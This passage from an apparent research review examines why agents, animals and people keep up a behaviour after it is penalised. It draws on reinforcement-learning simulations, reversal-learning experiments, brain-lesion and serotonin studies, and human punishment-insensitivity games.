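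A "drug" tile in the corner opposite the goal modelled addiction by giving a small bonus whenever the agent stood on it. At a bonus of 0.01 or 0.02, the agents almost ignored the tile. At 0.05 they spent half their time there, and at 0.1 about three quarters, because they could collect the bonus repeatedly while the goal gave its reward only once.

In the anxiety experiment, the agents received a penalty whenever a threat was in view. They could choose between a goal at the end of a corridor lined with lava and one in the open worth 15% as much. When the penalty was large enough, they always chose the less valuable goal.

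Prasad then trained the most severely affected agents further, either keeping the distortion or removing it. Each version had five agents, trained from different random seeds.

| Label | Distortion | Measure | After removal | Without removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Bonus on a drug tile | Time on the tile | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Checking | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.23 |
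| Mania | Penalty for having threats out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Depression | Cost for each step forward | Share of forward moves | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Anxiety | Penalty for having threats in view | Choice of the feared route | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Shock on the short route to the goal | Choice of the feared route | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Impulsivity | Steeper discounting of later rewards | Choice of the larger, later reward | 0.00 | 0.11 |

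Drug-seeking, checking and the approach to lava disappeared once the bonus stopped, but avoidance mostly remained. The agents' different experiences probably explain this. Without the bonus, every visit to the drug tile was worse than the agent expected, which pushed the policy away from the tile and back towards the goal. An avoidant agent gets no such signal when the dangerous route becomes safe, because its own route gives the same reward as before and it never learns what the other route now gives. Impulsive agents similarly kept taking a nearby reward of 0.5 when a reward of 1.0 was further along, because the nearby one had not become any worse.

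The avoidance figure of 0.20 has a 95% interval of ±0.39, exactly what one agent that always takes the feared route and four that never do would produce. So one of the five agents probably recovered completely and the others not at all. With outcomes this divided, an average over five agents is a poor estimate of how often recovery happens.

Prasad first tried to cure the avoidance by paying agents to take the feared route. This failed because they never went there to collect the payment. A temporary penalty on the avoidance route worked much better. It shrank to zero over the course of training, and Prasad then tested the agents in the original environment. The anxiety agents now chose the feared route 93% of the time and the post-traumatic stress agents 90%, figures that match 14 agents out of 15 and nine out of ten. Even with so few agents, chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement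 over one in five. (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p-values of about 0.005 and 0.02.)

The drug-tile result is evidence about extinction when a better alternative is available throughout. The other result shows that a penalty can end an avoidance habit, and that the change can outlast the penalty. The avoidance route still led to a goal, but the agents had learned to prefer it because the other route was penalised. To test persistence in the strict sense, Prasad would have had to penalise the agents for standing on the drug tile while still giving them the bonus.

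The drug-tile case suggests that an agent that repeats a behaviour should adapt to a new penalty, provided that it gives the penalty enough weight. The agent meets the penalty each time it repeats the behaviour, so it gets the kind of signal that the avoidant agents never got.

The evidence is also limited because the simulated worlds were tiny. Prasad describes the disorders as computational analogies that nobody has validated against human or animal behaviour. An additional test in a 3D environment covered how the distortions arise but not their removal. The paper's main text reports 60 runs of this test, but its appendix reports 36.

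### Networks that relearn slowly

A neural network can also be slow to drop a behaviour because of loss of plasticity, which *AltNet* (2025) defines as a gradual decline in an agent's ability to adapt to new information. The paper notes that the precise cause remains unknown. A closely related problem is primacy bias, an agent's tendency to overfit to its early experience. Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, report that primacy bias can severely reduce both learning speed and final performance.

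According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), plasticity loss takes two forms. A network may be unable to fit new data, or it may fit them but handle unfamiliar inputs badly. One suspected cause is that the network's parameters grow during training, so an update of the same size changes them proportionally less. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) instead suggests that each time the objective changes, the network starts with parameters learned for the previous objective, which may be a poor starting point for learning the new one.

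Learning can suffer for reasons other than plasticity loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise. Plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, and noise could speed it up in harder tasks but help to prevent it in easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates did more harm than plasticity loss. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the extent of plasticity loss in PPO agents depends significantly on how widely the policy varies its actions. Plasticity and exploration are therefore hard to separate, and an agent that rarely tries alternatives would also be slow to change, as explained earlier for saturated policies.

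Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, changed the task partway through training and compared how well different learning methods recovered. Scores were scaled so that random play is 0 and ideal play is 1. After Luo reversed what the agent observed, A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, ended at 0.326, while Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search, ended at 0.992. But when Luo reversed the sign of the rewards, both methods ended close to 1.

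This last result matters most here because a sign reversal turns a former reward into a penalty. A2C adapted almost completely to reversed rewards but could not adapt to reversed observations. Whether a network relearns therefore depends on what has changed, and a change of reward is not necessarily the hardest case. However, these final scores don't show how long the old behaviour lasted.

Reversing the controls also hurt performance in a small version of the video game Breakout. Disco103 averaged 9.8 points before Luo reversed them and 8.8 at the end of training. A2C and PPO ended at 5.2 and 5.3.

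In another experiment, Luo found that much of DQN's apparent inflexibility came from old data, a cause of delay separate from the network. DQN, a value-based method, stores past experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it. After Luo reversed the controls in a simple game of catch, Disco103 at first seemed to recover much better than DQN, with a lead of 0.516 in the area under the recovery curve. But DQN led by 0.090 when both methods had buffers of the same size, and by 0.315 when Luo emptied the buffer at the switch.

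The same thing could happen to the button-presser. Suppose it learns by sampling evenly from its last 10,000 presses, all of which earned 1 point. Once the penalty makes each press worth −1, the average of the stored outcomes doesn't reach zero until 5,000 of them are penalised presses. The agent would keep pressing for thousands of trials even if it weighted reward and punishment equally, learned from both at the same rate and had no habit of pressing.

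A network that has lost some of its ability to learn, or a replay buffer full of old experience, slows learning from rewards as well as penalties. Early experience can even make an agent too sensitive to penalties. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents that explore less after being penalised for unsafe actions early in training, so they keep learning from a narrow range of situations and remain too cautious. Undervaluing penalties is a different problem, which an agent would have even with a newly initialised network.

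This suggests a way to tell the two causes apart. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training a fresh, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy. The copy keeps the behaviour but regains much of the ability to change. It should stop pressing soon after it meets the penalty if the original persisted because of lost plasticity, but it will keep pressing if the agent counts the penalty at a quarter of its size. Resetting the network would also work as a test, but it can be risky. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, resetting a DQN agent to make it less cautious led to significantly more failures during training.

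### Penalties on an established behaviour

A few simulations do penalise an established behaviour. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), 150 agents each settled into a preferred state over 300 steps. The environment then made that state's payoff negative. All 150 agents left it, after a median of 152 steps, and the share of time they spent there fell from 94% to 6%. As in Luo's sign reversal, the penalty replaced the reward rather than being added to it.

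*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) proposes a task in which a red key is worth +10 and a blue key −1 until the two values swap. Tiwari claims that standard agents often keep picking the red key after the swap, despite the punishment, because their policies have no randomness left. This mechanism, again a saturated policy, is plausible. But Tiwari presents the claim as a reason for proposing the task, not as a finding, and Luo's agents relearned after a similar change.

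A less prominent experiment by Prasad is the closest match to penalising a behaviour that is still rewarded. Prasad trained agents normally, then introduced each distortion. In the anxiety version, agents that had already learned to reach a goal were now penalised for having threats in view, while the rewards for goals stayed the same. After 150,000 further steps, a quarter of the original training time, their avoidance was nearly as strong as that of agents penalised from the start.

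In Prasad's experiments, agents without a penalty chose the valuable goal behind the lava 73% of the time. Agents that had a penalty of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 or 0.3 from the beginning chose it 43%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the time, respectively. The intervals around these averages again match agents that either always or never took the route, with 13, 6, 3 and 0 out of 30 always taking it. So agents with the same settings and penalty made opposite choices because of chance events in training. One persistent agent is therefore weak evidence about how its designer weighted reward and penalty.

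Raising the penalty has the same effect on these agents as raising the weight they give it, so the figures fit the prediction that a lower weight on penalties means more persistence. They don't test it directly, because none of these simulations both varies how much agents weight reward against penalty and adds a penalty to a learned behaviour that is still rewarded. Such an experiment would be easy to set up with agents that have separate streams for reward and penalty. For now, only algebra supports the claim that an agent will press indefinitely if it counts a 2-point penalty at less than half its size.

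## Reversal-learning experiments in animals and people

Experimenters cannot set the learning rates of a monkey or a person, so they infer them from behaviour. One of the most common methods is to let the subject learn which of two options is rewarded, then switch the reward to the other option and measure how long the subject keeps choosing the first.

### A reversal, trial by trial

Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, ran the task with rhesus monkeys. Two unfamiliar objects each covered a small well. The monkey moved one object aside and found half a peanut if it had chosen correctly, or an empty well if it had not. A wrong choice had no penalty beyond the missed peanut. The monkey did 30 trials a day until it made at least 28 correct choices on one day and at least 24 on the next. The researchers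 then moved the peanut to the other object, and they repeated this procedure for nine reversals in all.

In this version the right choice is always rewarded, so a single empty well reveals the swap. The best strategy, known as "win-stay, lose-shift", is to repeat a choice that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't. It results in one error per reversal. Sang, Huang and colleagues gave a task of this kind to 32 people and three macaques (*Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, 2025). People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%. People typically recovered straight after the first error, while the macaques took several more trials.

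The delta-rule agent from the button example would do worse than either. As in extinction, its value for the old winner falls only gradually towards 0, which is also its value for the other option. With the same settings as before, it is still 73% likely to repeat the old choice after five misses, and it finds the new winner only because softmax occasionally selects the other option.

A win-stay, lose-shift model best fitted the people in Sang and colleagues' task, while a variant of the Rescorla-Wagner rule best fitted the macaques. The macaques may have registered unfavourable outcomes despite their slowness. The researchers scanned the animals' brains and trained a classifier on activity in regions that track prediction errors. It identified the best next action with 86% accuracy, against 63% by chance, and its answers were closer to the best strategy than the monkeys' own choices were.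 However, a classifier can detect information that the animal cannot use.

In the probabilistic version, the better option might be rewarded on 75% of trials and the worse one on 25%. A subject that switched after every unrewarded choice, or miss, would therefore keep abandoning the better option. Sang and colleagues compared rules that switch after a fixed number of misses in a row and found that switching after two worked best. The 37 people they tested on this version chose the better option on 71.6% of trials, close to the two-miss rule's 73.9%. People did worse than the rule on the two trials just before a reversal and better on the second trial after it. This pattern would be expected if people tended to leave an option slightly too early, the opposite of persistence.

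### Inferring that the rules have changed

A subject can treat the task as having two hidden states, "left is better" and "right is better", and work out which one currently applies, without keeping running values.

Suppose one option gives a reward on 75% of trials and the other on 25%, and the two swap on one trial in ten, on average. A subject that was certain on the last trial which option was better should now allow a 10% chance that they have swapped. The worse option is three times as likely to give no reward, so after one miss the chance rises to 25%. After a second miss in a row it is 56%, and the subject should switch. If swaps happen only once in twenty trials, two misses raise the chance to 39%, and a third miss is needed to raise it above 50%.

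Such a subject may therefore persist because it believes that change is rare, even if it gives losses full weight and has no habits. *Early Life Stress Affects Human Decision Making by Increasing Expectations of Volatility* applies a model of this type, in which the subject must infer which of two coloured boxes currently gives a reward more often. As the title indicates, the paper links early stress to a stronger expectation of change. In such a model, a person with that expectation gives up a losing option sooner.

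Recent comparisons suggest that people combine inference with gradual learning. In *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice*, the experimenters told participants that a reversal would come every 18 to 22 trials. The paper compares models by AIC and BIC, where lower scores are better. Both penalise extra parameters, BIC more heavily. On AIC, a mixture of the two strategies scored 193, gradual learning alone 224 and hidden-state inference alone 295. The mixture also scored lower than gradual learning on BIC (213 against 232), but that difference was not significant. Pure inference did worst, which is a little surprising because participants knew the schedule.

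*Computational learning phenotypes are not related to individual differences* reached a similar result with a different task, in which people positioned a bucket to catch bags dropped from a helicopter. The model that best described their behaviour combined gradual learning, inference about two hidden states, and slow forgetting of what had been learned about the inactive state.

The models that Kwon and colleagues found with their automated search also include forgetting. Participants chose among three options, of which one paid 80% of the time and the others 20%, and the best option changed every 15 trials. A model with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors had a BIC of 76.1, compared with about 70.6 for models with a single rate. (Lower is better, and random guessing would score about 99.) With 45 trials to predict, BIC adds about 3.8 points for one extra parameter,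 which accounts for most of the gap. The second learning rate did little to improve the predictions.

When the search started from the two-rate model, the best result had one learning rate plus forgetting. On each trial, the values of unchosen options shrank towards zero. Outcomes were either 1 or 0, so zero was the worst value an option could have. An option therefore loses value the longer it goes unchosen, which favours the participant's current choice. This works much like a choice trace, but the effect comes from forgetting. Kwon and colleagues derive the testable prediction that, after a reversal, people should be slower to take up the new best option the longer they have gone without choosing it.

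The two strategies may also alternate within one task. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) sorts sessions of a reversal task by accuracy on the trial right after the first error following a reversal. Both people and language models recovered after one error in "inference present" sessions and slowly in "inference absent" sessions. The quick recovery is partly a result of how the sessions were sorted, so the slow, steady climb in the other group is more informative.

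A model can also predict people's choices well without behaving as they do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that a model that only repeats earlier choices predicted human choices in a reversal task reasonably well. People repeat their choices on most trials, so predicting a repeat is usually correct. When the researchers ran the model on the task by itself, however, its behaviour did not match that of people. Modellers who want to explain reversal should therefore check that their model can produce a reversal when it performs the task by itself.

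### Sorting the errors

In a reversal task, a subject has to stop choosing the previously rewarded option, learn the new rule and start choosing an option that used to go unrewarded, as *Dissociable and Paradoxical Roles of Rat Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex* describes. A total error count combines failures in all three, so researchers usually divide it into separate counts.

Suppose the reward moves from option A to option B, and a rat then chooses A, A, A, A, B, A, B, B, A, B, B, B. The first four choices are perseverative errors, an unbroken run on the old option. The two later choices of A are learning errors, made after the rat had first tried B but before it chose B consistently. Laboratories define perseverative errors differently, and some count errors as perseverative for as long as the animal picks the old option more often than chance would predict.

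The first error in the run is unavoidable. The split also doesn't distinguish sticking to A from avoiding B, because with only two options they are the same act. An animal may have no trouble giving up A and still avoid B because B was never rewarded before. Researchers call this learned non-reward. *The rat's not for turning*, a review of inflexibility in animals, describes tests that separate sticking to A from avoiding B by replacing one of the old options with a new one.

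| Test | Old winner | Old loser | New option | A slow animal may be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | Stops paying | Starts paying | None | Staying with the old winner or avoiding the old loser |
| Perseverance test | Stops paying | Removed | Pays | Staying with the old winner |
| Learned non-reward test | Removed | Starts paying | Doesn't pay | Avoiding the old loser |

The replacement brings a complication of its own, because some animals are drawn to unfamiliar things and others are wary of them.

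Nilsson, Somerville and Clifton (2013), in *Dissociable Effects of 5-HT2C Receptor Antagonism and Genetic Inactivation on Perseverance*, used this approach with mice that had learned to turn one way in a maze for food. They reduced the function of one type of serotonin receptor, either by blocking it with a drug or by using mice that lacked the gene for it. The two manipulations affected perseverance and learned non-reward differently. A full reversal test alone would not have separated these two processes.

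*Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity* reports a test of methylphenidate, a stimulant often sold as Ritalin, in people doing a reversal task with three symbols. One symbol brought mostly rewards before the reversal and mostly punishments after it, a second did the opposite, and a third brought each half the time throughout. Someone who can't give up the previously rewarded symbol keeps choosing it after the reversal. Someone who has learned to fear the previously punished symbol stops choosing the other one but moves to the neutral symbol, and so misses the one that now brings rewards. In a two-option task, both people would look slow to switch. The drug's effects on learning depended on each person's working memory capacity, so an average over everyone who took it would be a poor guide to what it does.

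### Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex

For decades, researchers associated reversal learning most closely with the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes an early experiment in which macaques without this area took much longer to reverse than intact macaques and hardly improved with practice. Researchers then proposed two theories of what the area does. It might hold back the old response, or it might keep track of what each option is currently worth.

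Surgeons had usually removed the tissue by suction, which also cuts nerve fibres passing through it. Rudebeck and colleagues instead injected a toxin that kills cells but spares those fibres. Seven monkeys lost 77% of the area on average, yet learned reversals as quickly as 12 intact monkeys. In earlier studies, three monkeys operated on by suction did far worse on almost the same test.

The toxin clearly had an effect, because the same seven monkeys did poorly on another test, in which monkeys learned which of two foods each object hid. After eating their fill of one food, intact monkeys mostly switched to objects that hid the other, while the injured monkeys switched much less. So the injured monkeys could abandon an object that stopped giving a reward, but they had trouble abandoning one that still gave a food they no longer wanted, where there was no missing reward to learn from.

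To test whether the fibres were responsible for the earlier result, Rudebeck and colleagues used suction to remove a strip of cortex just 3 mm wide at the back of the area in three monkeys. Two had been intact and one had received the toxin. All three had already practised reversals, yet as a group they made many more errors than intact monkeys, and about as many as monkeys that had lost the whole area to suction.

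It is less certain which fibres matter. In *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024) removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction from one side of the brain in three macaques. On that side they found less of an enzyme that marks fibres carrying the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The loss was in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a neighbouring region that also contributes to reversal. They did not test behaviour, so the link between this loss and slow reversal is still a hypothesis. *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* also suggests that areas outside the central orbitofrontal cortex are involved. After nine macaques had learned reversal tasks, scans showed changes in grey matter at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex and in several other frontal regions,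 compared with monkeys that had learned no reversals.

The errors don't look much like persistence with the previously rewarded object. Rudebeck and colleagues describe monkeys with suction damage as unable to stay with the correct object once they had found it. Monkeys with strip damage benefited less than intact ones from both correct and incorrect trials, whereas an agent that ignored only negative feedback would have used its correct trials normally.

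In mice and marmosets, however, damage that spares the fibres does slow reversal learning. In *Measuring discrimination- and reversal learning in mouse models within 4 days*, injured mice learned the first rule as quickly as others but needed significantly more attempts to learn the reversed one. One mouse failed to reach the criterion in the two days allowed. *Lesions of the medial striatum in monkeys produce perseverative impairments* reports that marmosets perseverated after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex or to part of the striatum, a deeper structure.

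One reason for the difference may be practice. Rudebeck and colleagues note that the problem in rodents and marmosets is often temporary and limited to the first few reversals, whereas in macaques with suction damage it emerges only around the third or fourth. *Differential contributions of the primate ventrolateral prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex* suggests that repeated reversals lead animals to develop rules, which may depend on other regions. The effect of an injury could then depend on how much practice the animal has had. Results from patients are also hard to interpret. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* points out that injuries to the human brain usually damage passing fibres along with the cells.

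### Lowering serotonin

Serotonin is a chemical messenger that reaches most of the brain, including the prefrontal cortex. When experimenters deplete it across the whole forebrain, rats learn more slowly in general. In *Serotonergic Innervations of the Orbitofrontal and Medial-prefrontal Cortices*, the depleted rats needed more sessions than other rats to learn the original rule and two reversals, and the slowdown was not significantly larger for the reversals.

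Depletion in the prefrontal cortex alone seems to have a more selective effect. In *Prefrontal serotonin depletion delays reversal learning and increases theta synchronization*, rats learned where to find a reward under one rule and then had to learn the reversed rule. Depleted and intact rats did not differ significantly on the first rule. After the reversal, intact rats reached 70% correct by days 15 and 16, but depleted rats did not reach that level in 20 days of training. Each group started with only six rats, and the groups had shrunk to five and four by the end, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the first rule. *A dimensional approach to modeling symptoms of neuropsychiatric disorders* reports that depletion in the orbitofrontal cortex of marmosets selectively impaired reversal.

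People can lower their serotonin for a few hours by going without tryptophan, the nutrient the body makes it from. *Serotonin depletion impairs both Pavlovian and instrumental reversal learning in healthy humans* used this method in two experiments. One tested instrumental learning, in which people choose actions, and the other tested Pavlovian learning, in which a cue predicts an outcome whatever the person does. Depletion impaired reversal in both, and more so in people whose tryptophan had fallen further. Researchers had previously struggled to find persistence on the old choice after this treatment, perhaps because it depletes serotonin only mildly compared with the toxins used in animals.

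These results are hard to explain as weak learning from bad outcomes, for two reasons. First, the effect on chosen actions was most consistent at the second reversal, in rats and marmosets as well as people, but a subject that learned little from bad outcomes should already be slow at the first. Second, extinction was normal, both in the Pavlovian experiment and in marmosets with depleted orbitofrontal serotonin, whereas every mechanism in the earlier table that delays reversal, including habit, also delays extinction. Depletion may therefore affect something that reversal requires and extinction doesn't, such as going back to an option that previously failed. This explanation is tentative because the human extinction result involved cues, not choices, and none of these comparisons used the tests that replace one of the options.

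### What a slow reversal leaves open

A subject that reverses slowly may be learning little from bad outcomes, acting out of habit, failing to infer that the rules have changed, or rarely trying other options. Small changes to the task could help distinguish these causes. A subject that switches readily after being made to try the newly better option a few times had probably been exploring too little. A signal marking each reversal would help a subject that is poor at inference, but should help one with a strong habit much less. Experimenters can also test for habit by making the subject choose one option more often than another during training, while rewarding both at the same rate. A habit should be stronger for the option chosen more often.

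This list omits undervaluing a penalty because, as explained earlier, that does not necessarily slow a reversal. The peanut task, for instance, has no penalty.

Taking points away for wrong choices helps less than one might expect. Suppose that every choice either wins or loses 1 point, and the better option wins 75% of the time. An agent that gives losses zero weight treats these outcomes as 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1. This halves the difference between winning and losing and moves the midpoint, but a win is still better than a loss. If the agent's starting estimates are adjusted to match, its estimates for the two options cross on the same trial as those of an agent that counts losses in full, given the same choices and outcomes. In both agents, the estimate for the newly better option overtakes the other because that option now wins more often.

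The penalty-blind agent differs only in being less decisive. Its long-run values for the two options are 0.75 and 0.25, half as far apart as the true averages of +0.5 and −0.5. With a β of 3, it eventually chooses the better option about 82% of the time, compared with 95% for the agent that counts losses. If its β were 6, its choices would be indistinguishable from those of the other agent with a β of 3. A researcher looking for insensitivity to punishment this way, for instance in people with psychopathic traits, could therefore miss it or mistake it for ordinary randomness in choice.

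## Experiments that punish a response while it is still rewarded

Adding a penalty while leaving the reward in place, as in the button example, is a more direct test than a reversal. When psychologists ran this experiment on rats and people, many subjects carried on much as before. A common reason appears to be that they did not know which of their actions caused the penalty, a factor that none of the learning equations includes.

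### Two levers and a warning cue

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, trained 48 hungry rats to press two levers for food pellets. Each lever had its own timer and delivered food at most about twice a minute, so a rat got the most food by pressing both. For the next six days, an hour a day, both levers still delivered food, but about once a minute a press on one of them also turned on a tone or a flashing light for ten seconds. This warning cue ended with a half-second shock to the feet. The other lever turned on a different cue, with no shock.

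The rate of pressing gives three separate measures in this task. Pressing on the safe lever measures reward seeking. How much a rat slows down during the warning cue measures fear. Pressing on the punished lever between cues measures punishment learning, because nothing signals a shock at those times, and a rat has reason to avoid that lever only if it has connected the lever with the shock.

On average the rats feared the warning cue and pressed the punished lever less than the safe one. Individually they differed a great deal. A clustering algorithm put 15 rats in a group that strongly suppressed pressing on the punished lever, and 33 in a group that pressed it only a little less than before. (With three groups instead of two, the numbers were 17 and 27, plus four females that at first slowed down on both levers and later avoided only the punished one.)

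The researchers concluded that the 33 rats neither minded the shock less nor valued food more than the other rats. Fear of the cue that announced the shock slowed both groups about equally, and the 33 had pressed no more than the others before the shocks began. Once the shocks started, the 33 slowed down slightly on both levers. Rats do the same when shocks arrive regardless of what they do, so the 33 behaved as if they were not causing the shocks.

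The case against weak aversion is good. The case against reward dominance, the idea that the reward outweighs the punishment, is a little weaker. Pressing a timed lever faster earns hardly any more food, so the rate of pressing is only a rough guide to how much a rat wants the food. The slowing on the safe lever is harder to explain by reward dominance, though. Another possibility is that the rats knew which lever was dangerous but couldn't hold back. They did hold back during the warning cue, so any such failure would have to be specific to the punished lever.

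The timing of the shock may explain why so many rats did not connect it to the lever press that caused it. The shock came ten seconds after that press, and the rat could press either lever in the meantime.

### The same task for people

Experimenters can ask people what they think causes a penalty. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) turned the rat task into an online game called "Planets and Pirates" and analysed the results of 135 psychology students. Players clicked on two planets to trade with them, and each trade had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After two three-minute blocks, clicks on one planet also had a 20% chance of summoning a pirate ship, which took a fifth of the player's points six seconds later. Clicks on the other planet could summon a harmless ship. Half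 the times a ship appeared, players could spend 50 points on a shield.

A click on the pirate planet earned 50 points on average but carried a 20% chance of losing 20% of the player's total, an average loss of about 4%. Leaving aside the shield and the time when a ship was already on screen, anyone with more than 1,250 points lost more than they gained, on average, by clicking. A player with 5,000 points lost an average of 200 for every 50 earned. If that player knew the odds, they would want to continue only if they gave losses less than a quarter of the weight they gave gains.

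By the third block with pirates, 43 players strongly preferred the safe planet and 92 did not. The two groups disliked losing points equally, and the 92 liked winning them slightly less, whereas reward dominance predicts they would like it more. Both groups knew which ship attacked, but the 92 mostly failed to learn which planet brought it. A statistical model that used only players' beliefs about the cause of the attacks put 85% of players in the right group. Guessing that nobody avoided the pirates would have been right for 68%.

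This correlation doesn't establish that the missing knowledge caused the persistence, since players might have formed their beliefs to fit what they were already doing. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 404 people in all. After three blocks with pirates, players read on screen which planet had been attracting the pirates. They had to pass a short test on this before playing a final block under the same rules. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with 267 people from 24 countries.

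| Experiment | Players | Avoided from experience | Avoided only once told | Persisted even then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, different delays | 167 | 34 (20%) | 92 (55%) | 41 (25%) |
| 2023, different frequencies | 143 | 37 (26%) | 60 (42%) | 46 (32%) |
| 2023, different frequencies at equal cost | 94 | 33 (35%) | 39 (41%) | 22 (23%) |
| All three from 2023 | 404 | 104 (26%) | 191 (47%) | 109 (27%) |
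| Zeng and colleagues | 267 | 70 (26%) | 126 (47%) | 71 (27%) |

Nearly half of the players avoided the pirate planet only after someone told them about it. The points at stake had not changed, so a strong taste for reward or an indifference to losses can't explain why they had kept clicking. No comparison group played on uninformed, but these players had not shifted towards the safe planet in three blocks, and they would probably not all have worked it out in the fourth without being told.

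The shares apply only to attentive players. In the three experiments from 2023, the researchers excluded 371 of 775 people for failing attention checks or answering questions too quickly or too slowly.

### Players who persisted after being told

The researchers call the last group "compulsive", using the word only to describe what these players did. Compulsive players rated gains and losses much as the others did, and they had passed the test on what caused the attacks. Yet as a group they still blamed the safe planet for some of the attacks when asked again after the final block. Many corrected their beliefs but still did not change their clicking.

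Before the explanation, the compulsive players' choices looked just like those of the players who would soon improve. However, among players who faced the standard 20% risk, the compulsive players gained about 270 points on average in the block just before the explanation, while the others lost about 315. Some compulsive players may therefore have ignored the advice because their choices seemed to be working. But this difference accounted for only about 5% of the variation in who persisted, and after the explanation the compulsive players earned the least of the three groups.

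Zeng and colleagues tested whether habit was responsible. After each block, players estimated how they had divided their clicks between the planets and what division would have earned the most. A player acting out of habit might misjudge how they had clicked or admit that a different division would have earned more. In all three groups, both estimates closely matched the player's actual clicks. So the compulsive players were not clicking absent-mindedly, although people may tend to call whatever they have just done the best strategy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that these players learned something from the explanation but didn't turn it into a new plan.

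The ratings do not show whether compulsive players undervalue losses. A slider from "very negative" to "very positive" measures how unpleasant a loss feels, which is different from how many gains a player would accept in exchange for it. Someone who knew that a planet attracted pirates, but thought the income was worth it, would also recommend clicking on both planets. But undervaluing losses would not explain why players kept blaming the safe planet.

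The three groups seem fairly stable. When 128 of Zeng and colleagues' players returned after six months, most fell into the same group as before. A player's original group predicted the new one only moderately well, but better than questionnaires about habits, drinking or flexible thinking did.

Compulsive players may be no more common in the newer results than in the earlier Australian research. A news article from the researchers' university, UNSW's *Knowing better, doing worse* (2025), reports an increase and attributes it partly to the greater number of people over 50. Older people were overrepresented among the compulsive players, but the article compares the newer results with earlier shares of 35%, 41% and 23%, which match only the third experiment from 2023, with 94 players. The pooled results from that year are the same as the newer ones to the nearest percentage point.

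A group in Amsterdam also found the three profiles, in a sample of 188 people who were not patients. The conference poster *Assessing Punishment Sensitivity with a Novel Conditioned Punishment Task* (Mrkonja, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) reports no association between the profiles and measures of personality or psychopathology, including obsessive-compulsive behaviour, alcohol use, depression and anxiety. A link might still exist in a clinical sample, but a "compulsive" result in the game is not evidence of a compulsive disorder.

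### How strong, how soon and how often

More aversive punishers generally suppress behaviour better than milder ones, and very mild ones can even increase it, as Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues note in the first of the human studies. In the rat experiment, the current started at 0.3 milliamps and went up in steps to as much as 0.6 for rats that had not slowed down. The rats that kept pressing the punished lever therefore received larger increases but still did not avoid it, as one would expect if they didn't know where the shocks came from. The same paper cites evidence that insensitivity can diminish at high intensities or after longer training, so the range up to 0.6 milliamps may have been too narrow.

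Delay had no detectable effect in the first of the 2023 experiments, in which the ship appeared 0, 1.5 or 3 seconds after the click. But this was a weak test, because the attack always came six seconds after the ship, so the total delay varied only between six and nine seconds. Even with the shortest delay, players clicking at their average rate from before the pirates arrived, 47 clicks a minute, would have had time for about five more clicks before the attack.

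Frequency had a much clearer effect. Players avoided the pirate planet more when 40% of clicks summoned a ship than when 20% or 10% did. More frequent attacks also took more points overall, so Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues then gave one group a 40% chance of losing 10% of their points and another a 10% chance of losing 40%. The average loss per click was 4% in both groups, but the frequent, mild attacks deterred players more. Zeng and colleagues found the same. Players who had experienced rare attacks were also more likely to persist after the explanation.

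An agent that undervalues losses wouldn't behave this way, because a low weight shrinks mild and severe losses in the same proportion and the averages stay equal. An agent with a positivity bias would, because it learns more slowly from bad outcomes than from good ones. Suppose a penalty takes away an average of 1 point per press, leaving the reward aside, and the agent's positive learning rate is five times its negative one. The agent eventually expects to lose 0.29 points per press if the penalty follows 40% of presses, but only 0.22 if it follows 10%. The effect of frequency could therefore reflect either slow learning from bad outcomes or not knowing their cause. The explanation screen distinguishes these explanations, since a learner that relies only on its own outcomes would have gained nothing from reading it.

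### Cocaine despite shock

Addiction researchers usually attribute persistence under punishment to the drug's effects on the animal. According to the review *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, 20% of rats kept responding for cocaine despite mild shocks after 100 days of taking it, but not after 40 days. In another procedure, every rat that had taken cocaine only briefly stopped seeking it once the shocks began. *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* classifies 18% of its rats as highly compulsive, 41% as intermediate and 41% as low.

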